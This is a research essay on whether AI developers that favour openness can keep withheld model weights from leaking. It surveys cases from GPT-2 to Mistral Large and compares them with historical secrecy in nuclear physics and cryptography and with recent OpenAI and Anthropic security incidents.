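Several open-leaning developers have published a model's method while withholding its weights. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 in 2019, Google and DeepMind with their best-known large models of 2021 and 2022, and Meta with several video and speech generators. Mistral and Alibaba give many models away but keep some of their best for paying customers. No model whose only copies were on the developer's own machines is known to have leaked. This is limited evidence that open-leaning developers can keep models secure, because many of these models would have been worth little to a thief, and most of the valuable ones belonged to companies with very large security departments.

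### GPT-2: nine months and four partners

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs. OpenAI was then a lab of roughly a hundred people that published most of its research. It had trained four versions, with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, but released only the smallest. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that OpenAI feared people would use the three larger ones to write fake news, impersonate someone by email or flood social media with abuse. Staff had some warning, since OpenAI's 2018 charter had said safety concerns would reduce what it published.

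OpenAI released the larger versions one at a time, in May, August and November, and looked for misuse of each before releasing the next. Meanwhile it gave four academic partners early access. Cornell University tested whether readers believed the model's articles, the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism studied how extremists might use it, the University of Oregon looked for biases, and the University of Texas at Austin worked on detecting its output. Some of this access was through a secure interface, and some was under a contract that gave the partner the model itself. Solaiman and colleagues don't say which partner had which.

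The contract barred partners from passing the model to anyone else or using it for anything but the agreed research. Partners had to report every four weeks and send OpenAI any paper 30 days before submission, and OpenAI could block a paper only on safety grounds. Partners' liability was unlimited, which gave universities good reason to control who had the file. The terms took long negotiations, so this approach would not have worked for hundreds of applicants. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that each added partner makes a hack or a leak more likely.

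At four bytes per parameter, the largest version of GPT-2 took up about 6 gigabytes, small enough to fit on a memory stick, yet it doesn't seem to have leaked. Six months after the announcement, OpenAI reported that nobody had publicly released a language model of that size, and no leak made the news before OpenAI published the weights in November. Three years later, Stability AI followed a similar plan with Stable Diffusion, but the weights leaked within two weeks of the first hosted version, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Stability AI had offered the files to approved researchers through a public platform, whereas OpenAI had chosen four institutions and negotiated with each.

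GPT-2 was also a less tempting target. OpenAI watched online forums for signs of misuse and found that the people who discussed it had little technical skill. Their interest had faded by mid-May. The staged release kept reducing what a thief could gain. When the Cornell team asked people to rate the credibility of the model's writing out of 10, the largest version scored 6.91, and the version that anyone could download from August scored 6.72. Stealing the largest version in the last three months it was withheld would therefore have given a propagandist only about 0.2 points more credibility.

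### Rebuilding GPT-2 from public information

OpenAI withheld the full-size GPT-2 model for nine months, but other groups had the same capability after about six. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, none of which had published a full-size copy. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, had announced that he would publish one but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. In the surviving passages of his account, *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, Leahy complains mostly about Google's cloud tools, whose documentation he calls a "Kafkaesque nightmare".

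Later that month Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University with no experience of building language models, published their replication of GPT-2. *OpenGPT-2*, written with colleagues, puts the cost of training at about $50,000 in cloud computing, which Google donated. Like OpenAI, they collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up, but they had to guess how OpenAI had cleaned the text because its paper gave few details. They asked GPT-2's developers for clarification several times, without success. Even so, their model predicted text about as well as the original on most of the standard datasets they tried.

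Much of the code used to train a copy of GPT-2 came from Grover, a model for writing and detecting fake news. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, had built Grover with the University of Washington. Grover's developers also withheld the larger versions at first, giving some researchers early access, and released the model later in 2019. The code and settings needed only modest changes to train the GPT-2 copy. A lab that withholds a model therefore depends on what other labs publish, because the details missing from its own paper may be in someone else's code.

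Gokaslan and Cohen reasoned that so many people could replicate OpenAI's model that releasing their copy would mainly help those who wanted to detect machine-written text. In MIT Technology Review, Cohen argued that OpenAI's secrecy had slowed this defensive research more than it had slowed replication. Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, an industry and civil-society group to which OpenAI belonged, called the staged release a useful experiment. OpenAI partly agreed with the students, and Solaiman and colleagues conceded that secrecy could not stop a motivated group from replicating the model once OpenAI had described it and released a small version. When OpenAI released the last version in November, it noted that other developers had already released larger models, and it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

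Six months was still long enough for OpenAI and its partners to study the risks. But the delay lasted only because several groups with no obligation to OpenAI chose to keep quiet, and it ended when two students published their work.

Other small developers held models back, with similar results. Hugging Face decided in 2019 not to release some of its models. In March 2023 a Stanford University team withheld the weights of Alpaca, its chatbot based on LLaMA, but published the training examples and a method for reproducing it. The method cost under $600, so there was little reason to steal the weights. Volunteers posted their own versions within days, and Stanford released the weights that spring as differences from LLaMA's.

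### Google Brain and DeepMind before 2023

Google's two AI labs came closest to combining a publishing culture with closed models. Google Brain had published the transformer and released the weights of earlier language models such as BERT and T5. Between December 2021 and May 2022, the company published papers on five prominent models but withheld the weights of all of them: Google's chatbot LaMDA, image generator Imagen and general language model PaLM, and DeepMind's general language models Gopher and Chinchilla. The papers were detailed. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), on Gopher, runs to more than a hundred pages and covers the training data, hardware, number formats and ways to reduce costs.

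The Imagen paper, *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (2022), cites the risks of unrestricted access and the limitations of its training data as reasons for releasing neither code nor a public demonstration. Commercial motives probably also mattered, at least for a chatbot that might compete with Google's search engine. Google later widened hosted access. In 2022 it let small groups of outsiders try a second version of LaMDA through an app, according to 9to5Google, and by 2023 its cloud customers could use Imagen. Google has not released the weights of any of the five models, and no leaked copy is publicly known as of 2026.

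These models were worth stealing. Stanford's AI Index estimates that PaLM cost about $12 million to train. Its 540 billion parameters would have filled more than a terabyte and needed a rack of specialised chips to run. Chinchilla was probably the more attractive target. Its 70 billion parameters would have fitted on a portable drive, and DeepMind reported that it beat Gopher, which was four times its size, and OpenAI's GPT-3. For most of 2022, the public could not download a language model as good as Chinchilla.

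It is unclear how many people could have copied a withheld model. Google said in 2022 that hundreds of its researchers and engineers had conversed with LaMDA, according to Axios' *Chatbot AI has a mind of its own, Google engineer claims* (2022). However, people can talk to a chatbot without having a copy of its weights.

Google's 2024 *Frontier Safety Framework* set out five levels of security for model weights. The lowest, labelled "status quo", consisted of industry-standard measures such as multi-factor login and basic access control. The next level added locked-down storage for saved models. The level above that was the first to stop people outside the core research team from reaching the raw weights on their own authority, with exceptions for business need. This suggests that some people outside the core teams could still do so in 2024, and the rules were probably no tighter in 2022.

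On the other hand, Google had protections that few labs could afford. Google DeepMind's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) reports that the company developed, trained and stored its models on Google's own infrastructure. Central security teams watched Google's systems around the clock, and one group focused on insider threats. Researchers also had a practical reason to leave large models where they were, since they probably had nowhere else to run one the size of PaLM. According to The Star's *Google’s own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing* (2026), those at Google Brain pursued their own projects with minimal supervision, but they used credits to buy time on Google's chips through an internal market.

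Google's other secrets did leak. In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer who had tested LaMDA, became convinced that it was sentient and published conversations with it. Fortune (2022) reported that he had tried to hire a lawyer for the chatbot, and that Google had put him on leave partly for leaking confidential information. Someone who believes that a company is holding a person as property has a very strong motive to get the model out, but Lemoine is known to have released only text. Nobody outside Google knows whether he could have copied the weights or thought of doing so.

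At about the same time, Linwei Ding was uploading confidential Google files to his personal account, but the Justice Department does not list model weights among them. In May 2023, SemiAnalysis published an internal Google memo arguing that the company had no lasting advantage.

At least three people took or passed on confidential material from Google in about a year, and none of them is known to have taken a model. This is the best evidence in these cases that a company can keep its weights secret even when its documents and conversations leak. However, a spy who took Chinchilla for a government would have had every reason to keep quiet. The evidence is also less useful to a small open lab, which could copy Google's rules but not its security staff or private data centres.

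The models' capabilities stayed exclusive for much less time than their files did. DeepMind's Chinchilla paper showed that developers had been making models too large and training them on too little text. Meta applied that lesson to LLaMA, and reported in February 2023 that its largest version was competitive with both Chinchilla and PaLM. A week later LLaMA was on 4chan, so anyone could get a model comparable to Chinchilla eleven months after DeepMind described it, without breaching DeepMind's servers. Other developers matched Imagen about as quickly. In April 2023 a research group at Stability AI released DeepFloyd IF, which followed Imagen's design and scored slightly better on a standard test of image quality.

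### Meta's generators and Behemoth

Meta has shared some models with outsiders and kept others entirely in-house. It sent LLaMA to outside researchers, and the weights leaked within a week. It published papers on Make-A-Video (2022), Voicebox (2023) and Movie Gen (2024) but withheld the weights, and no leak seems to have been reported. A spokesperson quoted in BusinessGhana's *Meta built its AI reputation on openness* said in 2025 that Meta had never released everything it developed.

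Voicebox is the most informative of the three. The Stack reported that it could imitate a voice from a two-second recording, and in a statement carried by eeNews Europe, Meta cited "the potential risks of misuse" as its reason for withholding the model and code. The speech model had only about 330 million parameters, so a copy would have taken up little more than a gigabyte and run on a gaming computer, and fraudsters had an obvious use for it. Many Meta researchers at the time believed in openness, and many were leaving, including half of LLaMA's authors. If these conditions reliably led to leaks, Voicebox should have been among the first models to leak.

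But its appeal as a target didn't last. By late 2024 anyone could download voice-cloning models such as F5-TTS, which uses a closely related method. Open alternatives to the video generators appeared even faster. Meta described Movie Gen in October 2024, and Tencent released the weights of a capable rival, HunyuanVideo, that December.

Llama 4 Behemoth is a poor test of whether Meta could keep a dangerous model secure, because Meta seems to have held it back for disappointing performance. Nusca (2025) reported that Meta had delayed it after engineers struggled to improve it enough. Lockwood, in *Llama 4*, writes that Meta abandoned it over poor performance, and gives its size as two trillion parameters. Even at one byte per parameter, the file would be two terabytes, and a thief would need a large, expensive cluster to run the model. Meta had also used Behemoth to train the smaller Llama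 4 models, whose weights were free to download. Behemoth was still unreleased in April 2026, according to Codersera, a software company's blog, and no leak of it has made news. By then Meta was also keeping a newer flagship model, Muse Spark, closed, which *Life After Llama* describes as a break with the company's open-weights strategy.

### Mistral and Alibaba

Mistral and Alibaba withhold their stronger models mainly so they can charge for access. Both give away smaller or older models, which attract developers.

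Mistral became known for its downloadable models in 2023, then launched Mistral Large in February 2024 without releasing the weights. Customers could use it through Mistral's own service or Microsoft's cloud. A customer's employee had leaked miqu a month earlier, yet Mistral still offered to install its models on the machines of customers with sensitive data. This gave those customers access to the weights, so the weights' secrecy depended on the security of the customers' computers. Banks and governments often want models installed this way, and the option is a large part of the young European company's appeal over American rivals.

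No leak of Mistral Large became public, so the customers who received it were evidently more careful than the one who had miqu, or had less reason to share it. The model lost much of its value within months. In July 2024 Mistral let researchers download its successor, Large 2, and in December 2025 it released Large 3 for anyone to use. Mistral Medium 3, launched in May 2025, was closed, but as with Mistral Large, customers could run it on their own machines.

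Alibaba has released dozens of its Qwen models but offers the largest, the Max series, through its own cloud. Qwen2.5-Max came out in January 2025 and Qwen3-Max, with more than a trillion parameters, that September. Neither is publicly known to have leaked. Alibaba runs one of the biggest cloud businesses in China, so it can serve the models without giving customers a copy, and it already has to defend those servers for other reasons. A thief could also have used a free alternative, the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model whose weights Alibaba released in 2025. That model would have met most needs and was much easier to run.

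### What a thief would have gained

In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Sella Nevo said stolen weights are valuable mainly because the thief avoids the cost of training. He cited estimates of $78 million to train GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The largest GPT-2 cost about $50,000 to train, and PaLM about $12 million. Nevo said the arrival of better models matters to a stolen model's value in a race between companies or countries, but much less if the stolen model can help someone do something terrible, since it can still do that after its developer has moved on.

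The developers described here withheld models because they worried about fake articles, pictures and voices, or about losing sales, and none did so because tests had shown that a model could help with a weapon. Open models of similar quality usually removed the reason to steal the withheld ones within a year or two. A model withheld because it could help with biological weapons might stay worth stealing for much longer, including to people whose needs better commercial models would not meet.

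The models with the least protection were also the cheapest to rebuild. GPT-2, Grover and Alpaca came from small teams, while most of the expensive models were inside Google, Meta and Alibaba. Mistral was the exception, a young company with valuable models and no parent company to protect them. It did have a model leak, but the model was old and the leak came through a customer. An independent open lab that withheld a dangerous frontier model would be closer to Mistral's position than to Google's.

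| Model | How open the developer was | Why it withheld the weights | Who could reach them | How long they stayed in | Reported leak | Appeal to a thief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, largest version (2019) | Published most research | Misuse | OpenAI staff; possibly some of four partners | Nine months, until release | None known | Low; others rebuilt it in six months |
| Grover, larger versions (2019) | Non-profit and university; very open | Misuse | The team and researchers with early access | Some months, until release | None known | Low |
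| Alpaca (2023) | University; very open | Meta's licence and safety | The Stanford team | Weeks, until release | None known | Very low; copies appeared in days |
| LaMDA, PaLM, Imagen, Gopher, Chinchilla (2021–22) | Detailed papers, some open weights | Misuse and flawed data for Imagen; probably commerce too | Unknown; perhaps people beyond the core teams | Still closed in 2026 | Documents and conversations, but no known weights | High in 2022; protected by Google |
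| Voicebox (2023) | Papers and many open weights | Misuse | Unknown number of Meta staff | No known release by 2026 | None known | High for fraud, until open rivals appeared |
| Make-A-Video, Movie Gen (2022, 2024) | As for Voicebox | Not ready for release | Unknown number of Meta staff | No known release by 2026 | None known | Moderate; soon overtaken |
| Llama 4 Behemoth (2025) | As for Voicebox | Poor performance | Unknown number of Meta staff | Still closed in April 2026 | None known | Low; huge and disappointing |
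| Mistral Large (2024) | Many open weights | Sales | Mistral staff, Microsoft's cloud and some customers | No known release by 2026 | None known, but miqu leaked | High at first; soon overtaken |
| Qwen2.5-Max, Qwen3-Max (2025) | Dozens of open models | Sales | Unknown number of Alibaba staff | No known release by 2026 | None known | High, but with good free alternatives |

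## How well did earlier scientific institutions with open habits keep secrets?

Few of the AI models withheld by developers who favor openness could do serious harm, and the oldest case dates only from 2019. Physicists and cryptographers have withheld far more dangerous discoveries, and enough time has passed for historians to find out who learned of them anyway. Many of these scientists thought secrecy had no place in science, but some still kept secrets for years, though they seldom kept them from everyone.

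### Fission research in 1939 and 1940

In December 1938 chemists in Berlin found that a neutron could split a uranium nucleus, a process soon called fission. If each split released more than one neutron, those neutrons could split more nuclei in a chain reaction and perhaps cause an explosion. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, had worried about chain reactions since 1933. When news of fission reached him in New York, he began asking colleagues not to publish results that Germany could use.

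Most of the physicists disliked the idea of secrecy. According to the historian Spencer Weart, in *Scientists with a secret*, Enrico Fermi answered "Nuts!" and considered publication basic to scientific morality. Niels Bohr doubted that a fission bomb was possible, or that physicists could hide important results from military experts. Situational Awareness quotes Edward Teller's recollection of Bohr insisting that "secrecy must never be introduced into physics".

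Yet both men cooperated. When Szilard and Teller outvoted him in March 1939, Fermi asked the *Physical Review*, the main American journal, to delay the Columbia group's papers. Bohr drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to consult him before publishing anything on the subject. The plan gave researchers' careers some protection. They would still send papers to journals to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists and a rival group in Washington agreed to take part.

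Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused to join the secrecy pact. Szilard had written to him in February to say that a cable about secrecy might follow, but for weeks none came, and a letter from Fermi two days after Szilard's didn't mention secrecy. The French assumed that Szilard had given up, so they published their discovery that fission releases neutrons. When the formal proposal arrived, Joliot-Curie's belief in the international fellowship of scientists was one reason to refuse, but Weart also found more practical ones. The group found it hard to believe that every laboratory would honour a pact promoted by two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. They worried that if a competitor published first, they might lose the funding they needed to develop nuclear power. They also thought that a bomb was many years away, and that private copies circulating in four countries would reach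 Germany anyway.

Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's 1945 account of the bomb project, gives another reason: an American letter had gone to the *Physical Review* before all the Americans had joined the agreement, which apparently discouraged Joliot-Curie from joining. On either account, the researchers who had joined despite objecting on principle kept to the agreement, and it collapsed because an outside group expected others to publish first.

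As a result of the collapse, the French reported in April how many neutrons each fission releases, and within days two physicists in Hamburg wrote to the German military about a possible explosive.

A second attempt worked much better. In April 1940, the physicist Gregory Breit proposed a committee to control publication in American journals. Editors who were unsure about a paper sent it to Breit, who usually circulated it to a small panel of physicists and told the editor their decision. Smyth judged this publication review "very successful", though it was voluntary. The authors mostly gave up priority and recognition only temporarily. APS News (2024) describes a batch of 18 withheld letters and articles that the editor of the *Physical Review* sent for publication in March 1946, including reports of the discovery of plutonium. But the review had gaps. In June 1940, the journal printed a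 paper on element 93, which pointed towards plutonium, and the British complained.

Many of the same physicists took part in both attempts, so their training in open science can't explain why the first failed and the second succeeded. By 1940 the threat was more obvious, and a national scientific body was making the request. Weart thinks the French might have taken the first plan more seriously if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them.

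It is harder to say how much the secrecy hampered Germany. In spring 1940 Fermi's group found that graphite could serve as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to withhold the result, but he eventually withheld it. In early 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe measured graphite incorrectly and concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. Situational Awareness probably overstates the effect of Fermi's silence when it argues that it left the Germans unable to correct this mistake, which committed them to scarce heavy water and doomed their project. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, suspected that impurities had spoiled the measurement, and the army seems to have preferred heavy water partly because pure graphite was expensive.

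The secrecy was also easy to notice. TIME reported the voluntary censorship and said the *Physical Review* had so little to print that it now came out once a month instead of twice. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that leading American physicists had stopped publishing on fission, and wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. A publish-by-default lab could give itself away in the same way, because rivals will notice if it suddenly stops publishing on one subject.

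### Open discussion inside the fence at Los Alamos

The laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, opened in 1943 to design the atomic bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran the wider Manhattan Project, wanted a strict need-to-know rule. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, argued that scientists could not solve the problem if each saw only a fragment of it. He won permission for a weekly colloquium where the scientific staff could hear about the whole project. The rules on sharing information with outsiders were severe. Censors read the mail, and staff could not tell their families what they were working on.

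The open discussion probably saved time. In summer 1944 measurements showed that plutonium would not work in the simplest bomb design, in which a gun fires one piece of material into another. Within weeks the laboratory reorganised around implosion, which uses explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium. Staff who already understood the overall problem could change jobs quickly. Richard Feynman recalled that workers at the Oak Ridge uranium plant had stored dangerous amounts of material close together because nobody had told them what it was for.

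The public learned almost nothing about the atomic bomb project before the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945. Germany seems to have learned little more. When captured German physicists heard the news, hidden microphones recorded several of them refusing to believe it.

Los Alamos failed to keep the design of the plutonium bomb from the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team, reached Los Alamos in August 1944. In 1945 he gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the bomb, including its dimensions. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely followed that design. Theodore Hall, whom Los Alamos had hired from Harvard at eighteen, separately told the Soviets about implosion.

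Fuchs and Hall could learn their most valuable secrets from their own work, without the colloquium. Fuchs's job was to calculate how implosion would work, and Hall helped run experiments on it, so both would still have known about it under a strict need-to-know rule.

Open discussion at Los Alamos gave Fuchs a wider view of the project. Before that, he had worked in New York on separating uranium isotopes, under much tighter internal limits on sharing information. He passed on what he learned there too, but he knew little about the rest of the project. His courier recalled him guessing that the separation plant would be in Georgia or Alabama, when it was in Tennessee. Fuchs later said he understood the importance of plutonium only after he moved to Los Alamos. David Greenglass, an army machinist who couldn't attend the colloquium, could give the Soviets only rough sketches of parts he had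 seen in the workshop. But he also understood much less physics than Fuchs, so access doesn't fully explain the difference in what they passed on.

I think internal openness made the spies' reports broader and perhaps earlier, but the worst losses would have happened even without it. Vetting was a bigger failure. British security officers had reports of Fuchs's communist connections, and Groves accepted Britain's assurance that he was reliable.

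Historians have identified four Soviet spies at wartime Los Alamos. If about three thousand people worked in the laboratory, that is a little over one in a thousand across roughly two years. This is one of the few real figures for how likely an insider is to betray a secret. It comes from an unusual period, when the Soviet Union was an American ally and many young scientists sympathised with it, and it leaves out any spies who were never identified.

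Hall said decades later that he had acted because he feared an American monopoly on the bomb. A researcher at an open AI lab who thinks that no single company should control a powerful model might reason similarly. However, Hall gave his secrets to one government and did not publish them.

### The secret that IBM kept

The best evidence that researchers with open habits can keep a secret comes from IBM. In the early 1970s a team there designed a cipher that the US government adopted in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard (DES). Coppersmith (1994) revealed in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* that by 1974 the team had known of a powerful way to break ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis.

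The attacker encrypts two messages that differ in a known way and follows the difference instead of the messages. At each round the cipher combines the data with part of the key. Writing this operation as ⊕, the key k cancels out of the difference between two inputs a and b:

(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b

The attacker can therefore follow the difference without knowing the key until the data reach the cipher's lookup tables, called S-boxes. A given input difference can come from 32 pairs of inputs, and there are 16 possible output differences, so an even spread would give each output difference two pairs. But some output differences are much more common, and in one of Coppersmith's examples, eight of the 32 pairs produce the same one. The attacker can chain such likely steps through the rounds to predict the final difference, then use the message pairs that match the prediction to work out the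 key.

The IBM team designed the S-boxes so that no more than eight of the 32 pairs produced the same output difference, and arranged the wiring to spread a difference through many S-boxes. The attack is therefore impractical, because it needs about 160 trillion messages chosen by the attacker and encrypted by a machine that holds the key.

The US government published the full Data Encryption Standard cipher but not the reasons for its design. IBM withheld the reasons after discussions with the National Security Agency, which makes and breaks codes for the government, because they would have revealed an attack called differential cryptanalysis. Outsiders found parts of the method in the late 1980s, and Sean Murphy published it in 1990. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir then developed it in a series of papers. In a note added to their book, *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*,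 they wrote that IBM had kept silent for 18 years.

Differential cryptanalysis is the kind of know-how that should be hard to protect, because one cryptographer could explain the central idea to another over lunch. The people who kept it secret worked for a company whose researchers published widely, and they were not physically isolated from outsiders. If habits of openness reliably led to leaks, someone should have leaked it.

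But conditions favoured secrecy. Coppersmith names ten developers, including himself, and mentions several consultants, so few people at IBM had to stay silent. They could still take credit for a famous cipher, and they kept the secret for national security rather than market share. Nobody knows whether a foreign intelligence service also learned the method, because it would have kept quiet.

Because IBM and the NSA kept quiet about DES's resistance to differential cryptanalysis, many people suspected them of hiding a weakness in it. Cipher designers elsewhere did not know that they had to defend against this attack, and the Japanese company NTT published a cipher, FEAL, that turned out to be vulnerable to it. Outsiders also worked out several of IBM's design rules by studying the published S-boxes, much as a rival can learn about an AI model by using it.

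Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, is a useful comparison because nobody there expected to publish. In 1970 James Ellis showed that two people could communicate secretly without first sharing a key. Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found another the next year. Academics independently invented both methods and published them in 1976 and 1977, but GCHQ didn't disclose its work until 1997. So although the agency kept silent for more than twenty years, it had sole knowledge of Cocks's method for less than four. IBM and the NSA alone knew of IBM's attack for about fifteen years. The difference evidently depended more on how many outsiders were working on each problem than on either institution's culture.

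After disputes in the late 1970s, many academic cryptographers voluntarily began sending their papers to the NSA for comment when they submitted them to journals. In *What price security* (1983), Dale Corson reported that researchers had sent in about 50 papers and that the NSA had suggested changes to only a couple. Some researchers refused to take part. Corson thought the arrangement worked because the field was small and everybody knew everybody else, and that it would not suit most other fields.

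### What went wrong at the weapons laboratories

By the 1990s Los Alamos and its sister laboratories had decades of experience with secrecy. *Science at Its Best, Security at Its Worst* (President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, 1999) examined them after allegations that China had stolen warhead designs. The panel interviewed more than 100 witnesses and found security dreadful. The laboratories had at various times declared thousands of classified documents lost, and their computer security was naive at best. Every year they admitted more than 1,500 visitors from countries the government considered sensitive, without adequate checks. Los Alamos had bought more than four weapons for each armed guard, but the panel noted that a spy didn't need to enter by force and could probably just apply for a pass and start a conversation.

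The panel partly blamed culture, citing "low regard for and, at times, hostility to security issues" and some scientists' fatalism or naivety about protecting nuclear know-how. Officials told the panel that researchers resented rules from administrators who did not understand their work. The Department of Energy, which owned the laboratories, delayed carrying out a presidential order on security.

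This is good evidence that scientific culture can weaken security, even where everyone knows the secrets are dangerous. But the department was also badly organised. One laboratory, Sandia, had answered to nine security offices. The department had gone through nine secretaries in 22 years, so officials could defeat a reform by waiting for its sponsor to leave. The panel pointed out that NASA and the defence research agency DARPA combined advanced science with respectable security, which suggests that management mattered at least as much as scientists' attitudes. The comparison is rough, since foreign spies probably wanted warhead designs more than most of what NASA had.

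The panel also could not establish how much damage the poor security had done. It found that spies had certainly obtained sensitive information in some cases, but for most of the alleged losses it had only plausible inferences about what was taken and how. It also accused the department's critics of exaggerating.

Stricter rules then caused problems of their own. John Hamre, a former deputy defence secretary, led a commission on science and security at the Department of Energy from 2000 to 2002, and summarised its findings in *Science and Security at Risk*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology. After two scandals at Los Alamos, the department imposed new security measures everywhere, including at laboratories that did no classified work, and morale fell. In one scandal, investigators suspected the physicist Wen Ho Lee of giving secrets to China. In the other, two hard drives of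 classified weapons data went missing and were found weeks later in an area that investigators had already searched twice.

Hamre was mainly concerned about a breakdown of trust between scientists and security staff. Scientists thought security staff cared more about showing compliance than protecting secrets, while security staff thought scientists could not be trusted without detailed rules. He called scientists the first line of defence for national security, and argued that a laboratory can neither do creative science nor protect secrets unless the two groups trust each other. He also warned that scientists would get around rules they found arbitrary, and that good ones might leave. His article gives little data on either point, so both warnings rest mainly on his judgement as an experienced official.

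### High walls around narrow areas

Hamre proposed protecting a few sensitive "islands" well and no longer trying to protect the whole "ocean" of ordinary science around them. A panel chaired by Corson had recommended much the same thing twenty years earlier. The Reagan administration worried that the Soviet Union was acquiring American technology, and in August 1982 the Pentagon had nearly 150 papers withdrawn from one engineering conference. The panel's report, the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), accepted that the Soviets were obtaining a lot of valuable technology. But equipment sales and espionage had done more damage than open scientific communication, and among the serious losses the panel examined, it saw no documented case that resulted directly from such communication.

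The panel therefore wanted universities to restrict research only if a technology met all four of its conditions:

- it was developing fast, with little time between basic science and application;
- it had direct military uses, or had both civilian and military uses and involved production techniques;
- its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant advantage in the near term;
- the United States was the only source, or any other sources were friendly countries with equally good controls.

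Even then, most such research would need only mild limits, such as a 60-day period in which the government could request but not require changes to a paper. Where information had to stay secret, the panel wanted the government to classify it strictly and guard it carefully. Corson later summed up the approach as building "high walls around narrow areas".

Corson's example of the opposite approach was the government's list of militarily critical technologies. It ran to 700 pages and was itself secret, so exporters could face heavy fines under rules derived from a document they were not allowed to read. With a short list, people can remember what they must protect, and guards can concentrate on it. The panel also favored narrow restrictions because of what it called "security by accomplishment", the idea that open research would help the United States invent things faster than its rivals could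 copy them.

That last argument doesn't apply well to a model withheld because it is dangerous, since a stolen copy stays dangerous after its developer has moved on. The case for concentrating protection on a narrow area still holds, and a set of weights is a very narrow area.

Limiting secrecy to a few topics also assumes that someone can tell in advance which topics are dangerous. Joliot-Curie's group considered the danger in 1939 and in good faith judged it remote. Outsiders may also be able to deduce a secret from related public material. In autumn 1945, nine physicists at the University of Pennsylvania set out to learn how the atomic bomb worked and publish their findings. Physics Today's *Openness and secrecy* (2012) describes how they started from the government's own published report and deduced sensitive information.

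### A fact, a design and a file

The historical secrets differ from model weights in ways that partly help an open lab and partly hurt it.

Some of the secrets were facts, such as the number of neutrons that fission releases. Anyone with the right equipment could discover them, so secrecy could only delay their discovery. The existence of a technology is also a fact, and the National Academies thought it was probably the most important one. After Hiroshima, every government knew that a bomb was possible and could confidently invest in building one. Similarly, a lab that announces it has withheld a model because of a certain capability tells its rivals that the capability is achievable.

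Fuchs gave the Soviets a design, which helped them avoid mistakes, but they still needed plutonium, factories and skilled people. By common estimates, he and the other spies saved them a year or two. The National Academies panel thought that people rarely learn practical know-how from papers or short conversations, and mostly acquire it by working alongside those who have it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues worry more about casual talk, probably because some AI methods are easier to describe than a manufacturing process.

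A file of weights is the finished product, so a thief with enough computing power could run the model the same day. Situational Awareness compares stealing one to the Nazis obtaining an exact duplicate of every bomb at Los Alamos. The comparison is apt, except that a file, unlike a bomb, can be used more than once and copied without limit.

However, no outsider will discover the same weights independently. Fuchs could write down much of what he knew from memory, but someone stealing weights has to copy them through a machine, where the lab has a chance to stop it.

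The Lee case is the nearest historical parallel. Over several years, Lee moved a large collection of nuclear weapons simulation software from a secure computer system to an open one and copied much of it to portable tapes. Prosecutors never charged him with giving anything to China, and in 2000 he pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling the data. Investigators never recovered some of the tapes. Hamre observed that downloading files is far easier than photographing drawings page by page, as earlier spies had to.

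Stealing a model also requires less understanding than stealing a bomb design. Greenglass's sketches were crude partly because he did not know how the bomb worked. An employee who knew just as little about AI, but had permission to copy the weights, could hand over the entire model.

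## Do closed developers do better, and what does a record without leaks prove?

Testing the claim that open habits weaken security requires a comparison with developers that don't have them. OpenAI has kept the weights of its leading language models closed since 2020, and Anthropic has never released the weights of a Claude model. Both have had security failures. No known failure gave an outsider the weights of a leading model, but some of OpenAI's know-how leaked, and Anthropic lost control over who was using a model it had withheld as dangerous.

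### What OpenAI and Anthropic lost

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and copied details of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their latest work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models, according to two people familiar with the incident quoted in *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (The Star, 2024, reprinted from the New York Times). Outsiders still don't know which methods the posts described, so they can't tell whether the loss was trivial or serious. Researchers have to explain their methods to one another even if they never publish them, so OpenAI had the same free internal discussion that critics expect at a publish-by-default lab.

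Anthropic had several failures in quick succession in 2026. In March, a wrong setting in its content management system exposed information about Mythos Preview, a model it had not yet announced. Later that month, it accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool, as *Closing the AI Security Gap* recounts.

The third failure is the closest parallel to an open lab withholding a dangerous model. In April Anthropic decided that Mythos Preview was too good at hacking for general release, and gave access only to about 40 companies that would use it to improve their defences. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using it since the day Anthropic announced it. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model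 Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the group guessed where to find the model from information about Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had taken from the AI training company Mercor.

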